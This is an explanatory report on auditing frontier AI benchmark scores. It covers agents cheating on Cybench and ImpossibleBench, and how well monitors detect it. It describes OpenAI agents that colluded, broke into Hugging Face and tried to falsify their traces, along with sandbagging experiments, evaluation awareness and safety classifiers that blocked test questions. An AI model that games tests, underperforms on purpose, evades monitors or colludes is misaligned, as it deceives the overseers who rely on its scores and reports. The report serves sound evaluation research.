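*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), from Dreadnode, is the fullest published audit of this kind. It tested 22 models from seven developers on 23 medium-difficulty tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of capture-the-flag exercises from past competitions. Competitors have published solutions to many of these exercises, and the agents had web search. Each model tried each task three times, once with no instruction about cheating, once with a standard instruction to solve the task legitimately, and once with a severe one with a list of prohibited actions and a threat of automatic failure.

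This produced 1,518 traces. A Claude model read each one and classified the agent's actions, and a program then searched all the traces for telltale patterns. The model looked again at anything only the program had flagged, and a person settled any remaining disagreements. Kouremetis and colleagues left out one run of 23 tasks, in which Grok 4.20 stopped without taking any action.

The pass rate includes every pass, while the solve rate includes only passes with no sign of cheating. The last column of the table gives the share of all attempts, successful or not, in which the model tried to cheat.

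| Instruction | Attempts | Clean passes | Cheated passes | Pass rate | Solve rate | Attempts with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 506 | 132 | 78 | 41.5% | 26.1% | 33.0% |
| Standard | 483 | 174 | 30 | 42.2% | 36.0% | 18.6% |
| Severe | 506 | 174 | 11 | 36.6% | 34.4% | 8.5% |

With no instruction, 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%) involved cheating, and 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. Cheating also hid large differences between models. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each passed 19 tasks, but had 8, 11 and 15 clean passes respectively.

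Kouremetis and colleagues treat the solve rate as the measure of genuine capability and conclude that cheating inflated some scores up to fivefold. Their data suggest that this measure understates what the models can do. The fivefold case is GPT-5.4, which passed 10 tasks with no instruction, only 2 of them cleanly. Under the standard instruction, it solved 9 cleanly. Opus 4.8 went from 8 clean passes to 20. Both models could evidently do many of the tasks they had cheated on, but those tasks did not count toward their solve rates.

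When a model is free to cheat, its solve rate is therefore a lower bound on what it can do, and its pass rate is too high. If the audit caught all the cheating, the run with the standard instruction puts the models' honest success rate on these tasks between 36.0% and 42.2%. The original 41.5% was then too high by about five points at most, rather than the fifteen that the first solve rate implies. The original figure was still poor evidence, because nobody could have known how small the error was without the audit and the second run.

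The audit also counts a search for a published solution as cheating even if the search finds nothing, so some of the 78 cheated passes may have come from honest work. Such cases are hard to identify afterwards. *BenchShield* (2026), which studied 456 agent traces, found that ordinary logs almost never establish whether an attempt to cheat affected the score.

The procedure could also miss cheating. The Claude model tended to overlook it in traces of more than 100 messages, which is why Kouremetis and colleagues added the pattern search. But when both the model and the search found a trace clean, the procedure accepted the verdict automatically, and the study doesn't estimate how much cheating both missed. Each tested model also ran only once under each instruction. Kouremetis and colleagues calculate that two runs can differ by about four tasks out of 23 by chance, so the totals across all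 the models are much more reliable than the comparisons between them.

Telling a model not to cheat takes almost no effort, and these results strongly support doing it, but eight models still had cheated passes under the severe instruction. Cheating through web search fell from 161 cases to 25, while probing the test's own files rose slightly, from 15 to 20. In one trace, Qwen 3.6 Plus found a published solution and wrote that it should not read it. About eighty messages later, with its own attempts still failing, it read the solution and used it.

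Evaluators get better protection by removing the opportunity to cheat. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline and limits internet access in security tests to approved sites and software package installs. It allows some access in security tests because security researchers use documentation and online tools, and a test that blocks these resources could underestimate what a model can do in practice.

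### Why earlier audits found so little, and whether Cybench was saturated

CAISI's 2025 audit found successful cheating in 0.3% of its Cybench logs. A 2026 study by Stein, Brown and colleagues, which Kouremetis and colleagues discuss, put it at 3.4%. Both figures are far below 37.1%, but the three percentages measure different things.

CAISI divided the number of successful cheating cases by the number of all attempts, including failed ones. By that method, Dreadnode's figure is 78 out of 506, or 15.4%, which is still about fifty times CAISI's. CAISI's percentage is based on four cases, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, and the other models in its logs were mostly older and weaker. CAISI counted only tasks that a model had solved by finding the answer online, and called the result a lower bound. Its agents had to reach the web through general programming tools, while Dreadnode's had search tools.

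Stein, Brown and colleagues looked only at passes and found cheating in 16 of 464. They counted a pass as cheating if the model had found a public solution or overwritten the tests. Dreadnode also counted searching for a public solution and any probing of the test's files.

Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluators' standard instructions may already have suppressed some cheating. This can't explain CAISI's low figure, because CAISI says it neglected to tell models not to look up flags or solutions on Cybench. Newer models, easier searching and a wider definition are more likely reasons. No study has varied these factors one at a time, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

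The high rate matters for Cybench because Anthropic had described the benchmark as saturated. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, Anthropic reported pass rates near 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 without any audit of the traces. In Dreadnode's runs with no instruction, each of the 23 tasks had at least one pass, so the raw results would have suggested that current models could do them all. But on five tasks, every pass involved cheating, and these five accounted for 40 of the 78 cheated passes.

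Three of the five tasks were within the models' ability, since some models solved them cleanly once told not to cheat. On the other two, none of the 18 passes in 130 attempts across all conditions was clean. Cybench may therefore have had hard tasks left that couldn't be identified from the raw scores.

Dreadnode's study doesn't prove that Anthropic was wrong. Each model had one attempt per task, limited to 30 minutes, and Opus 4.6 might have solved more tasks with more time. Stronger models have appeared since. But unaudited pass rates could not establish that models had mastered tasks whose solutions could be found with a search.

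### How well automated screening works

Any large audit depends on a model noticing what another model did, often in a very long record. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests this with HackBench, which contains 169 traces of agents cheating while doing machine-learning research. In 41 of them, the agent cheated of its own accord. For the other 128, the researchers had a model insert cheating commands into existing traces and adjust the later output to match. The monitor has to identify the cheating command in each trace, and the median trace has more than a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is cheating.

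HackBench scores a monitor by its precision, its recall and a combination of the two called F1. Precision is the share of flagged commands that really were cheating, and recall is the share of cheating commands that the monitor flagged. If a trace has four cheating commands and the monitor flags five, three of them correctly, its precision is 60% and its recall 75%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

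F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In this case F1 is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35, or 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a monitor can't get a good F1 by flagging everything or by flagging only the most blatant case.

The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, had an average precision of 69.68%, an average recall of 72.64% and an average F1 of 64.88 out of 100. GPT-5.6 Sol caught nearly as much, with a recall of 68.55%, but only 54.84% of the commands it flagged were cheating. (Putting Opus 5's averages into the formula gives about 71, because Li and colleagues work out F1 for each trace separately and then average the results.)

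HackBench tests whether a monitor can identify exactly where in a trace the cheating occurs, which is harder than deciding that the trace needs review. Opus 5's F1 of 65 therefore doesn't mean that it missed a third of the cheating agents. If a trace has one cheating command and the monitor flags it along with one innocent command, F1 is only 67, even though a human reviewer would find the problem at once.

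HackBench also can't show how often a monitor would wrongly flag an honest agent, because it has no honest traces. That rate matters a great deal when cheating is uncommon. Suppose 50 of 1,000 passes involved cheating, and a monitor catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the honest ones. It will flag 45 cheated passes and about 48 honest ones, so an evaluator who subtracted every flagged pass from the score would remove more honest passes than cheated ones.

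Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor substitute for reading the trace. In AISI's security tests, every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. When asked about it, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. AISI checked its monitor against cases that people had found by hand, and treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor still misses some cases. People also review the traces for the capability results AISI publishes.

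### Tests that measure cheating directly

A test can also make cheating easy to identify by leaving no honest way to pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took existing programming tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written descriptions. If the description specified a function that returns 4, the altered test might require 5. The instructions gave the description priority over the tests, so a model could pass only by violating the description. For the tasks from SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues confirmed that the original, correct fix failed the new tests.

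GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks in a set based on SWE-bench, which involves large software projects, but on only 2.9% of a similar set based on LiveCodeBench, which has short, self-contained problems. The prompt's wording mattered as much. On a second set of LiveCodeBench tasks, where the altered tests contradicted each other outright, a stricter prompt lowered GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. The loosest prompt told models to follow the description and also pass all the tests, which no program could do without cheating, so some of the cheating under that prompt may be due more to the instructions than to the model.

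Zhong and colleagues tried several ways to reduce cheating. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated it, but also lowered scores on the original, possible tasks. Letting models stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of tasks from 54% to 9%, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. Because every pass on an impossible task is cheating, these passes are also useful for testing monitors. Models acting as monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the short problems, but only 42% to 65% on the large projects.

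Impossible tasks show what a model does when it can't succeed honestly. Evaluators can't use them to measure how many of the model's passes on an ordinary benchmark came from cheating, because most ordinary tasks have an honest solution. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) keeps the tasks possible and plants a shortcut that leaves a record whenever an agent uses it. Evaluators can be certain of every detection, but they miss any other shortcuts an agent finds, so the measured rates are lower bounds.

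Gray Swan, a security start-up, launched the latest comparison of current models, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 private scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

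The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too wide to be an accident of the test, but smaller gaps could be. With 25 scenarios, a model that always cheated in two of them and never in the rest would score 8.0%, the same as Gemini 4 Neon. If Gray Swan had left out those two, the model would score zero. The scenarios also cover more than fooling a grader. In one that Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. This should worry an evaluator, but it has little bearing on whether the agent's benchmark passes were earned.

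Other results depend on the choice of tasks in the same way. Kouremetis and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by METR that leading models cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST and in more than 30% on RE-Bench. METR's time-horizon suite draws on both. Kouremetis and colleagues also found that Anthropic's models cheated more than any other developer's when given no instructions, at 44.2% of attempts, whereas Anthropic's newer models are among the seven best on Gray Swan's tracker. The models, tasks and temptations to cheat all differed between those two tests. Evaluators still need to audit a benchmark even when the cheating rate was low on a different set of scenarios.

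### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. Early accounts, including The Decoder's, had said they were after the answers. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and some 700 of those joined the attack.

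The agents also looked for ways to falsify their own traces because they mistakenly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. Auditing a trace is of little use if the agent can edit it, so the evaluator has to record the agent's actions somewhere the agent can't reach. Margins of error also usually assume that separate attempts are independent, which isn't true when agents share their discoveries, as they did here.

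METR's review covered a single week, and we can't infer from it how common such behaviour is. But cheating has disrupted more than one evaluation of OpenAI's models. AISI reports that cheating significantly affected METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI later reported an ExploitGym score for GPT-6 Astra as well. Nothing in METR's review suggests that Astra cheated to get that score, but only an audit of its passes can show whether they were earned.

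## Checking whether a score is too low

Auditing a model's passes can only lower its score, so evaluators need to check its failures too. A model that has the skill may have been given too little time or poor tools, had its answers blocked by a safety filter, or failed on purpose.

### Weak elicitation

Even changing the testing software can affect a score. In January 2026, METR replaced Vivaria, its own system, with AISI's public framework Inspect, and ran five models on the same tasks in both. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect, while GPT-4o had 9.2 minutes and 6.0. In a task-by-task comparison, both models scored significantly higher in Vivaria, probably because its prompts and tools suited them slightly better. The other three models showed no significant difference. When METR repeated the comparison on its revised suite, o3's two horizons were almost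 equal, at 116 and 119 minutes.

The number of attempts matters more. A model that succeeds on 20% of attempts has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. The 20% figure is relevant to a customer who will run the model once. An attacker who can see immediately whether a break-in worked can keep trying, so the 67% figure is a better measure of the danger.

Evaluators also limit how much computing a model can use on each attempt. They usually set this budget in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) plotted scores against budgets on seven benchmarks. Models could summarise earlier work when they ran out of room and submit up to 999 answers per attempt. The table gives the average gain for six models on five of the benchmarks. TerminalBench consists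 of command-line tasks and HealthBench of medical conversations. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget, which makes the benchmarks easier to compare.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
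| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's gain was only 1.3 points, but the budget grew by only about a third. At the same rate, a tenfold increase would add about nine points. The FrontierMath result is less certain because McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 of its problems, so the gain amounts to fewer than one and a half problems per model.

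McFadyen and colleagues check whether a score has levelled off by measuring its gain over the last doubling of the budget. They divide that gain by 0.301, the base-10 logarithm of 2, to get a rate per tenfold increase, and treat anything under one percentage point as a plateau. If a score rises from 60% to 61% over the last doubling, the rate is 3.3 points and the model is still improving. If it rises to 60.2%, the rate is 0.7 points, which counts as a plateau. By this rule, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the largest budget, and none were on HealthBench.

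A score that is still rising at the largest budget tested is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A plateau is better evidence of a limit, but only for that setup, since the score might rise again with different tools.

The scoring in this experiment was also generous. An attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was right, and in half the runs the model learned whether each submission was correct before trying again. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. A scientist with an unanswered question has no answer key, so the larger gain is weak evidence of how a model would perform in research. Feedback is more realistic in hacking, where an attacker can usually tell whether an exploit worked.

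Hacking tests also provide the clearest evidence that small token budgets hide ability. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised scores by roughly the same number of points. AISI's later *More compute, more capability* found that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The larger budget also made the growth trend over the past year about 60% steeper, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

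When evaluators fix the number of tokens a model can use, they miss its successes on the most difficult tasks first. On AISI's hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person needs. AISI estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. A token budget that is more than enough for short tasks can therefore make long ones impossible. One simulated network attack takes an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

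Larger token budgets are affordable for many tests. At 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average, so 100 tasks with five attempts each would cost around $5,000. Irregular, the security company that worked with AISI on the March study, suggests comparing budgets by cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost falls as a larger budget brings more successes, then rises once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that would fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is useful for judging which attacks would be profitable, but an evaluator looking for a model's limit has to use a larger one, as a well-funded attacker would.

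More effort can also lower a score. On FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort. At higher settings it solved the assigned problems more often, but it also made small unrequested changes to other files, which the grader counts as failures. Evaluators should try several settings rather than assume that the highest one gives the best result.

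Fine-tuning is a stronger check than changing the prompt or the budget. The evaluator trains the model on correct solutions to some of the tasks, then tests it on others. If its score jumps after a handful of examples, the model probably had most of the skill already, because so few examples could hardly have taught it from scratch. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) cites an argument that changing the model itself gives a more cautious estimate of what it can do than prompting, although better training might still raise the score. Fine-tuning also requires correct solutions, which may not exist for the hardest tasks.

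### When safeguards block the answer

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, programs that screen each request before it reaches the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how this caused trouble for independent testers. The classifiers were meant to flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or building AI models. In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered flagged requests. Testers who connected their own software to Fable 5 got refusals for those requests unless they had switched on the same fallback.

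Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards were deliberately cautious and affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Benchmarks contain far more questions on the restricted subjects than ordinary conversations do. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's main index went to Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long projects. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

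How an evaluator treats refusals can greatly change a model's score. In Vals AI's test of Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, the model scored 93.18%, the second highest on the leaderboard, when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions. When refusals counted as failures, Fable 5 scored 55.56% and ranked 94th.

Together, the two scores give a minimum for Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered, though neither alone measures its ability. The 37.6-point gap between them consists of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 got right, so Fable 5 answered at most 62.4% of the questions itself. It got 55.56% of the full set right, which means its accuracy on those it answered was at least 89%. It might have done better or worse on the blocked questions, which the classifiers had selected by subject. Evaluators should report the refusal rate and the score on answered questions alongside any combined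 score.

Evaluators who look for blocked answers can usually find them easily. Refusals cluster in a few subjects, and a switch to another model should appear in the logs. Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch separately from the answer, so testers who read only the answers could mistake Opus 4.8's work for Fable 5's. When AISI searched the records of its past tests, it found some less obvious "soft refusals", where a model avoids a task without openly declining it.

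Evaluators can measure the effect of the safeguards directly if the developer lets them test the same model with the safeguards removed. In September 2026, Anthropic published a similar comparison of Claude Fable 5.1, which is public, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards and is available only to approved users. The two have identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training. On the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic reports 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1.

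*The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a 2026 post by the blogger paddo, quotes a launch-page footnote that attributes the gap to tasks where an older, less precise version of the cybersecurity safeguards intervened. Paddo points out that the benchmark covers subjects such as physics simulation and formal proofs rather than hacking, so the safeguards were blocking harmless work. He is slightly too confident in treating the gap as clearly larger than chance. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the 5.1-point gap is 1.8 to 2.3 times its own standard error. Anthropic's account of the blocked tasks is better evidence than the gap alone.

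Fable 5.1's score is the right one for a customer deciding whether to pay for the public version. Mythos 5.1's score is more relevant for judging what the model could do if someone got around the safeguards. Anthropic went further in its automated biology and chemistry tests and used a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards. Scores for a protected model can also go out of date when the safeguards change, even if the model stays the same. For example, Anthropic revised its system card for Fable 5 after changing the safeguard on AI development so that it handed requests to an Opus model.

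### Can models recognise a test?

To sandbag (underperform on purpose) only during tests, a model must be able to tell tests from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a mathematics exam may still do its best, so evaluators need separate evidence that a model recognises tests and that it holds back in them.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured the first of these abilities in 12 models. It used 413 records of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions. Each model read the records and answered up to five questions about each one, such as whether it probably came from a benchmark or from a working product. If four of five answers pointed to a test, the record got a score of 0.8.

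Li and colleagues summarise the results with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test record gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had a higher AUROC than the same company's older models.

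These figures measure what models can recognise when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted or whether they then act differently. The method also assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The results also depend on which real records are used. All the models that Li and colleagues compared rated sessions with Claude models as more realistic than sessions with GPT or Gemini models, and the effect was large enough to change the models' ranking.

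Evaluators also count how often a model writes in its reasoning that it might be in a test. EvalDetectBench cites Anthropic's report that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. It also cites Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, which found them in up to a third of the runs in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet schemed. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says the rate in its automated behaviour tests was similar to that of earlier models. A low rate is weak reassurance, because a model can recognise a test without writing about it.

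Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for this unspoken awareness. Anthropic used a tool that turns the activity at a given word into a short description in plain English. In one test, an early version of Mythos 5.1 spent months of simulated time talking to an emotionally dependent user. Nothing in the conversation mentioned a test, but the tool described one of the model's replies as part of "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". The model still behaved well, but in other cases its internal activity suggested it thought the situation was fake, and it took an unauthorised action. Anthropic mostly examined transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, so these findings can't show how often this happens in ordinary tests.

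Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. In 2025, however, Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Evaluators who can adjust a model's internal activity could run a test with and without the adjustment and compare the scores. An outside evaluator once declined to issue an alignment assessment, a judgement of how a model tends to behave, because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

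More realistic tests reduce the problem without removing it. In one method, which researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2025, evaluators take a real conversation, remove the last reply and have the new model write another. Li and colleagues found that the original model's style affected how realistic the conversation seemed even after they replaced the last nine messages. Developers can also measure how easily models recognise each benchmark and report this alongside the score.

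### AISI's sandbagging exercise

Evaluators often look for sandbagging by comparing a model's scores across tasks of different difficulty. Suppose they expect a model to pass about 18 of 20 easy hacking tasks, based on its other results. If it passes only eight but solves several harder ones, bad luck is not a plausible explanation. A missing tool, a refusal or an ordinary gap in the model's skills might still explain the result, so it is only a reason to investigate.

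In 2025, AISI tested this and other methods in an exercise with Anthropic and FAR.AI, a research non-profit (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). A red team prepared five models and trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, to underperform unless their input contained a secret password. The organisers used the password to confirm the hidden ability. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, while Oak did so only on hacking exercises. The other three models were not trained to underperform, but two had odd habits that might look suspicious, such as overusing double negatives.

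A blue team then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models. It had the models' weights, their results on five tests, and, for comparison, a weaker model it knew to be honest. In a second stage, the team had another 80 person-hours and could also retrain the models. The table shows how likely the team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | Actual behaviour | After the first stage | After retraining |
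|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first stage and two in the second. It would have got two or three right on average by tossing a coin for each model. The team's percentages probably overstate its confidence, because it could win only by putting every sandbagging model at 90% or more and every honest one at 50% or less.

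Reading the traces badly misled the team. They found nothing suspicious in Cedar's traces and concluded that Cedar was the only model safe to deploy. Yew was a copy of the honest comparison model, with extra layers that did nothing except make it look bigger. The team expected a larger model to do better, so they found Yew's ordinary mistakes suspicious. An automated reviewer treated Baobab's 49.9% score on GPQA Diamond as a possible sign of deliberate calibration because it was so close to 50%.

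Trying different prompts worked little better. One prompt raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by eight points, which correctly increased suspicion of it. But prompts unrelated to the tasks, including Bible verses, often helped honest models as much as sandbagging ones. The team never found a principled way to tell the two kinds of improvement apart.

Reading the models' internal activity was more promising. The team trained probes, which are simple classifiers that detect patterns associated with dishonest statements. The probes gave Cedar high dishonesty scores on many tests where it was sandbagging. But they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives and failed to detect Oak's sandbagging, so the team didn't trust them enough to act on the correct signal about Cedar.

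Retraining on the test itself worked best. For each test, the blue team repeatedly trained the suspect model on one correct solution from a stronger model. Cedar's scores rose well above their original level, and the team correctly identified it. The team ran out of time to try this with Oak on the hacking exercises. When Taylor and colleagues tried it after the game, the model's score rose by about 35 points, so the team would probably have caught Oak. Training on a different kind of task was less reliable, so evaluators should train on the task they are worried about. Training models not to refuse did not restore any hidden ability.

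Retraining restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it also helped honest ones. Baobab, an honest model, gained ten points on GPQA Diamond, so the team kept wrongly suspecting it of sandbagging. One of the tests was noughts and crosses against an opponent that always played the same way, so after seeing one winning game, most models could copy the moves and win nearly every time. Even Oak's gain was far larger than the 13 points that its password unlocked, so removing the sandbagging can't explain all of it.

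A jump in score after retraining is therefore weak evidence that a model was hiding something. This matters less to an evaluator who only needs a cautious estimate of what the model can do, because the score after retraining is the better estimate either way. But AISI argues that detecting sandbagging still matters, since a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways.

The exercise used small numbers and older models, and the organisers had directly trained the two sandbagging models to underperform. A model that started hiding an ability on its own might reveal this in its reasoning and so be easier to catch, or it might resist retraining better. Later work has much the same limitation. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* restored hidden abilities in eleven models by changing their internal activity and matched the results of fine-tuning,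 but researchers had trained all eleven to underperform. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes two standard ways to create test cases for such research, instructing a model to underperform or training it to do so.

### Do deployed models sandbag?

These experiments show that a model can underperform when someone tells or trains it to. They don't show that any released model does so of its own accord, and AISI and Anthropic found no case of it in the searches they have described. AISI looked for obvious signs of sandbagging in its past test runs, across many models and tasks, and found none, though it did find some evaluation awareness.

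Anthropic checked for sandbagging in 800 randomly chosen transcripts from its tests of dangerous abilities in Mythos 5.1. The helpful-only version produced 500 of them on biology and chemistry tasks, and the standard version produced the other 300 on cybersecurity tasks. A model rated each transcript for signs of sandbagging, and none scored above 1 out of 10.

If the rating model would have noticed every case of sandbagging, finding none in 800 transcripts implies a true rate below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. If it would have noticed only one case in ten, the limit rises to about 4%. The audit, which Anthropic calls lightweight, relied on reading transcripts, the method that failed to catch Cedar. It is good evidence against frequent, clumsy sandbagging but only weak evidence against careful sandbagging. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was better than most earlier Claude models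 at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning when instructed to. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Fine-tuning could provide stronger evidence. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, from October 2025, reported no evidence that models can keep sandbagging after being trained on correct answers to the task. It hypothesized that current reasoning models can't, but called for experiments to confirm this. AISI's exercise, published two months later, fits that hypothesis, although it tested only two sandbagging models.

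Many outside evaluators can't run this check because they aren't allowed to retrain the models they test. They can raise the budget, try other tools and count the refusals, but they have to rely on the developer to find out whether training on a few correct examples would make the model much better at a dangerous task.

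## Choosing tasks for a harder test

A model may pass nearly every task evaluators have, even after they account for contamination, cheating and weak elicitation. To find its limit, they need tasks that it fails for lack of skill. A task can be hard because it requires rare expertise, takes a long time, has never been solved, or is unlike anything the model was trained on. Each kind of difficulty has its own drawbacks, and each causes some failures unrelated to ability.

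### Expert questions that models fail

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used current models to decide which questions were hard enough. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, submitted original questions with short answers and full solutions. Several leading models attempted each question before any reviewer saw it. A question went forward only if the models failed it or, for multiple choice, if they did worse on average than random guessing. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped the contributors improve their questions, and a second round of review selected the final 2,500.

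The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

Keeping only the questions that models fail selects for hard questions, but it can also keep two other kinds. Some have a wrong answer key, and others are questions the model usually gets right but happened to miss.

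Suppose experts submit 10,000 questions. Each model gets 8,000 of them right 95% of the time and 1,500 right 5% of the time. The other 500 have wrong answer keys, so the models always fail them. The table shows what remains if the evaluator keeps only the questions that one model fails on a single attempt, or only those that four models all fail.

| Kind of question | Submitted | Kept after one model | Kept after four models |
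|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for the models | 8,000 | 400 | 0 |
| Hard for the models | 1,500 | 1,425 | 1,222 |
| Wrong answer key | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Share with a wrong key | 5% | 22% | 29% |

With one model as the filter, 400 of the 2,325 remaining questions are easy ones that it missed by chance. If the same model took the finished test, it would score about 19%, up from zero, without having improved at all. Filtering with four models removes these chance misses but makes the share of wrong answer keys even larger. (Real models tend to slip on the same questions, so a few easy ones would survive.)

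Humanity's Last Exam shows signs of both problems. GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the finished exam and o1 8.0%, although the filter was meant to remove questions that leading models could answer. Phan and colleagues attribute these scores to chance in the models' answers. They kept the questions that models answered correctly by chance, and warn that small changes in scores near zero are not good evidence of progress.

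*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the wrong answers. Outside specialists judged every question, several models attempted each one eight times, and a team of in-house experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The 73% that were repaired or left uncertain were not necessarily all wrong, because a question could count as uncertain when the reviewers lacked the expertise to settle it.

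The change in scores gives a better idea of how many questions were faulty. On average, eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. If those questions account for nearly all of the improvement, they made up about a quarter of the exam. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse similarly estimated that about 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers could be wrong. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as part of their evidence, so some corrections may have moved the answer key towards answers that models already gave, though experts made the final decision on each.

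More review before release would have caught many of these faults, and reviewers should expect a much higher error rate among filtered questions than among the original submissions. Even with thorough review, a filter of this kind shows only that the models of one particular month fail a question, not whether the question is slightly too hard for them or far beyond them. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% within a year of the exam's release. By November 2026 the best model had scored 80% on the refined subset, HLE-Diamond.

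### Longer tasks

Evaluators can also make a test harder by giving models longer tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the tasks behind its original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post criticising METR's task suite, argues that METR needs tasks that take 16 hours to five days.

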